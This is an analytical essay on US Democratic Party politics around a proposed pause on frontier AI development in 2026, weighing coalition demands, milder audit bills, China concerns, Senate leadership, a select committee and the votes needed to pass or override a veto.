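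No wing rejects audits with emergency powers, and each could accept them. Safety-focused legislators want to catch dangerous models. Abundance Democrats prefer testing to a halt because it lets development continue. Sanders and Casar would need a system of model reviews anyway, since their pause ends when one is ready. Unions and anti-monopoly progressives would be harder to win over, because unions would want states to keep their own laws and anti-monopoly progressives would want the government, not the companies, to set the standard.

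Opposition to preemption also unites unions protecting state workplace rules and anti-monopoly progressives who want state attorneys general to be able to sue. This coalition has already won once. The House passed Trump's 2025 budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). A coalition can stop a law much more easily than it can pass one, because its members can vote no without agreeing on an alternative.

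### Weak demand and milder measures

Groups that worry about AI are spending their effort on things other than a pause, which is consistent with the view that it has stalled because few groups put it first. The AFL-CIO asks for bargaining rights, and the nurses' union endorsed the data center moratorium rather than the September bill. Even the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause, signed two joint letters to Congress in 2026 that did not ask for one.

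Some AI safety groups care intensely about slowing AI, but they court both parties. Although this may help pass a law, it gives them less power over Democratic nominations than a union has. A new Democratic effort could still take up the cause. In November, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that one group was looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028.

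The data center moratorium supports this explanation. It also divided the unions and angered the abundance wing, but it spread quickly because residents near the planned sites made it their top priority.

A related explanation is that milder measures satisfy the demand for action. If so, we would expect alarmed politicians to strengthen their existing bills instead of switching to a pause, and Trahan has strengthened hers. In her December 1 essay, she said she was updating the FRONTIER Act to deal with new risks, including AI that improves itself. Under the bill, outside evaluators would work inside the largest labs, and companies would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a developer to make specific fixes, and could pause its models if it failed to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk.

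That would fix a major weakness in the July text, which did not clearly require a company to follow its verifier's advice. As Trahan describes it, the new power also would not require the government to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Each order would still apply to one developer, so its competitors could continue. But a Democrat who supported this bill could truthfully say she had voted to let the government pause dangerous AI, so she would have less reason to endorse Sanders's bill.

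Trahan and Sanders both treat the November votes on data centers as a message from the public, but Trahan concludes that voters want rules and Sanders that they want a halt. The essay also counts the survival of state AI laws in Illinois, California and New York as a success, although the summary of Trahan's own July bill listed all three among the laws the bill would preempt.

The availability of milder measures seems to best explain why safety-focused legislators have not backed a pause. It explains the unions' position less well, since most of them have not campaigned for emergency powers either.

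### China, money and the calendar

Fear of losing to China evidently doesn't rule out every limit on AI, even for a Democrat who wants to win. If that fear were the main obstacle to a pause, we would expect Democrats who declined to support one to say so and to resist any limit that could slow American companies. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado fits only half of that description. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reported that he wanted to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. He also doubted that AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement. Three days later, he asked his party's leaders to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which might slow American companies more than any audit would.

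Trahan says the China argument "has been debunked", because California is still home to many of the world's top AI companies almost a year after its frontier AI law took effect. That is good evidence about the effects of reporting rules, which cost a large company very little, but almost no evidence about the effects of a law that would make the same companies stop. Fear of China probably does keep some Democrats from supporting a unilateral halt, but it can't explain why the many unions and antitrust advocates who rarely mention China haven't endorsed one either.

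Before the midterms, Democrats were willing to attack the AI industry but not to promise a pause, and a month after the vote the leading contenders still had not endorsed one. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026), published on October 30, described Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. Money and electoral caution should have had a different effect, keeping Democrats quiet before the election and making them bolder afterward.

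Electoral caution should also matter less in safe seats. Most House Democrats have little to fear from a Republican, yet only a handful have called for a pause. This is weaker evidence against caution as an explanation than it seems, because super PACs can also spend in primaries, as Leading the Future did against Alex Bores in Manhattan.

The midterms gave Democrats a new reason to be cautious about a pause. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, attributed the Nasdaq Composite's largest single-day loss partly to concern about the regulations Democrats were planning. A party about to run Congress can't ignore a market drop as easily as a party in opposition can. If investors reacted that badly to the prospect of regulation, party leaders could expect them to react worse to a pause.

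Timing also explains a good deal, because alarm became widespread only in August and September. On September 11, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". Sanders and Casar published the full text of their bill 12 days later, and lawmakers were soon leaving to campaign. By the Senate's last week before the midterms, the only AI measure with a plausible chance was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

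The bill had therefore been public for only about ten weeks by early December. Sanders's health insurance bill took four years to go from no cosponsors to many, so the short list of supporters is weak evidence that Democrats have considered the pause and rejected it. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because alarmed Democrats took positions within hours of Coxon's resignation, mostly in favor of certification, audits or a new agency. If timing is the main obstacle, the bill should start gaining cosponsors in 2027 even without another incident.

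### Who controls the agenda

The pause's failure to become the party's position in 2026 mostly can't be explained by party leaders and committee chairs keeping it from getting a hearing. Republicans controlled both chambers, so Democratic leaders could not have scheduled a vote. Even a bill with a Republican sponsor had trouble. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

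From January, Democratic leaders will have that power. In practice, the Speaker decides which bills reach the House floor. Members can force a vote over the Speaker's objection only if 218 of them sign a petition. The Senate majority leader has the right to speak first and by custom decides which bill senators take up next.

That made the contest to lead Senate Democrats important for AI, though few senators voted mainly with AI in mind. Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer in mid-November after progressives called for new leadership. *Van Hollen Challenges Schumer for Senate Majority Leader* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) noted that Schumer already insisted he had the votes. Sanders backed Van Hollen, the contender who in September had wanted to "pump the brakes" on AI until rules were in place.

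MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) counted more than 15 public commitments to Schumer and six to Van Hollen. The six were Sanders, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and three incoming senators: Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota and Troy Jackson of Maine. Slotkin is a moderate, which suggests the argument was partly about age and style. Some senators wanted a younger messenger or complained that Schumer's long tenure left no room for others to advance. The two candidates agreed on most issues.

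Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on December 1, according to two sources cited by ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It was the first contested election for the job in more than three decades. The caucus will have 56 members, so six votes are unaccounted for. In the secret ballot, Van Hollen got twice as many votes as he had public supporters.

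The result is weak evidence of how many senators want a pause. Even if all 12 of Van Hollen's voters wanted one, which is very unlikely, they would be only about a fifth of the caucus. After the vote both men talked about the economy. Van Hollen promised a "populist agenda", and Schumer said the party's program would have a "mid-American flavor" because so many new members came from red states. Those members have reasons to be tough on data centers, but they are not obvious votes for a halt to AI development.

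### The select committee

Hickenlooper used the leadership race to ask for commitments on AI. In a November 19 letter to both candidates, he called the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats had to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day that would support outside evaluation of models, address cyberattacks and biological weapons, and hold companies accountable. He also asked the candidates to "consider" a ban on recursive self-improvement and a select committee on AI.

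In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, a special panel that a chamber creates for one subject. He said Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate its AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress, an influential Democratic think tank, prefers a joint committee of both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats AI systems that automate AI research as a threat urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The think tank is therefore proposing a committee in response to nearly the same danger that led Casar to write "Ban RSI".

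One practical argument for it is that AI bills now go to many committees, and none is responsible for asking whether the rules as a whole would stop a dangerous model. In the Senate, Commerce handles most technology policy, Judiciary handles much of the law on liability, and Elizabeth Warren's Banking Committee handles export controls.

The senators about to chair those committees have the most reason to object. A new panel would compete with them for witnesses, staff and attention. It would need months to start work, and Democrats could lose time on bills that are nearly ready. Most select committees also can't send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would have to approve the new panel's recommendations anyway. In his letter, Hickenlooper tries to reassure the chairs by saying that the panel could "complement" their work. On November 20, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes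 select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest way to establish guardrails.

House Democrats had a similar quarrel over climate change after they won the House in 2006. Nancy Pelosi, the new Speaker, wanted a select committee. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". Pelosi got her committee in March 2007, but without the power to write bills. Its chairman, Ed Markey, later cowrote a major climate bill with Dingell's successor, and the House passed it in June 2009. A committee without that power can still prepare people to write a bill, but the House passed this one more than two years after the committee was created, and the Congress that starts in January will last only two years.

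House leaders have promised to act quickly on AI but have said little about what they would do. On September 13, Hakeem Jeffries, now the incoming Speaker, said in an interview that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). He is still waiting for the framework from the commission he appointed, whose leaders favor audits, guidelines and shutdown powers. A Speaker usually brings up bills that unite the majority. The pause would divide it, so Jeffries has little reason to schedule a vote unless many more members sign on.

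Agenda control thus explains little about why the party has no position on a pause, but it will strongly affect whether the party ever has to take one. Of the other explanations, weak demand and the appeal of milder measures fit the record best. They also reinforce each other, because a group that doesn't make a pause its top priority is easily satisfied with a milder measure.

### The votes a pause would need

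With every member voting, a bill needs 218 votes to pass the House. Democrats will have at least 260 members, so they can lose 42 of their own and still pass one without Republican help. But the New Democrat Coalition alone had more than 100 House members in 2025, and its platform opposes strict regulation of model development in most cases. The 2009 climate bill lost 44 Democrats. If a pause lost as many from a caucus of 260, it would get 216 votes and need two Republicans to pass.

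Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so a pause bill would need four Republicans, plus one more for every Democrat who voted no. If ten Democrats voted no, it would need 14 of the 44 Republicans, almost a third. Hawley might vote for it, but even he has proposed evaluations rather than a general halt.

Democrats could get around the filibuster by abolishing it for ordinary bills, which takes only a simple majority, but many senators have been reluctant to do that. They could instead use budget reconciliation, which also needs only a simple majority but is limited to measures that mainly concern taxes and spending. A tax on AI companies might qualify, but a pause would not, because its main purpose is to forbid something. Sanders's public wealth fund would therefore be easier to pass through reconciliation than his pause.

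Neither method gets a bill past the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation. Overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republican senators and 28 to 30 Republican representatives, depending on Louisiana's runoffs. If 44 House Democrats defected, the override would need around 74 House Republicans, or about two in five of them.

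Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of ordinary vetoes. It overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defense bill, which he had vetoed partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. The defense bill is a better place than most to attach AI rules because members of both parties want to pass it. A requirement to report dangerous incidents might become law as part of it, but a pause on the country's most valuable industry would more likely cause the whole bill to fail.

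Trump could change his mind, especially after a disaster, and he has agreed with Xi to discuss common guardrails. Unless he does, a pause can't become law before a new president takes office in January 2029, and Democrats who endorse one before then are mainly stating a position.

### Endorsing a bill that cannot pass

The prospect of a Trump veto could make a pause easier to endorse. A representative who votes for one in 2027 won't have to explain a canceled data center or a delayed medicine, because the bill won't cause either. She can satisfy worried voters and let Trump take the blame for the veto. House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal or weaken the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, when they knew he would block the bills. Repeated votes like these can make a position standard in a party.

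A shared demand can hide disagreements within a party. When Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency in 2017, they could not agree on a replacement for the health law, and repeal failed in the Senate. Democrats who endorsed a pause without settling its threshold, its end or its relation to China could face the same problem if they controlled both in 2029.

Other members find a pause harder to endorse because they would face attack advertisements and a quarrel with the building trades without getting a law. House Democrats from competitive districts remember the 2009 climate bill for this reason. They voted for it, but the Senate never passed it, and Republicans used it against them in 2010, when Democrats lost 63 seats. The recession and the health law probably did more damage, but leaders have since had good reason to spare vulnerable members a vote on a bill that can't pass.

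Opponents can also exploit a symbolic position. In 2019 Senate Republicans called a vote on the Green New Deal, a broad climate resolution that several Democratic presidential candidates had cosponsored. No senator voted for it, and 43 Democrats and allies, including the sponsors, voted "present" to avoid a split. Republicans won't control the Senate floor in 2027, but they could still try to force a vote on the pause by offering it as an amendment.

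Presidential contenders face a different calculation because the next president could sign a pause into law. A contender who endorses one is making a promise that voters could expect them to keep in 2029. This gives contenders a reason to be cautious, but it also makes their endorsement worth more to supporters of a pause than a vote in the House. A nominee who wanted a pause could put it in the party's platform even if most of the party's wings had never asked for it.
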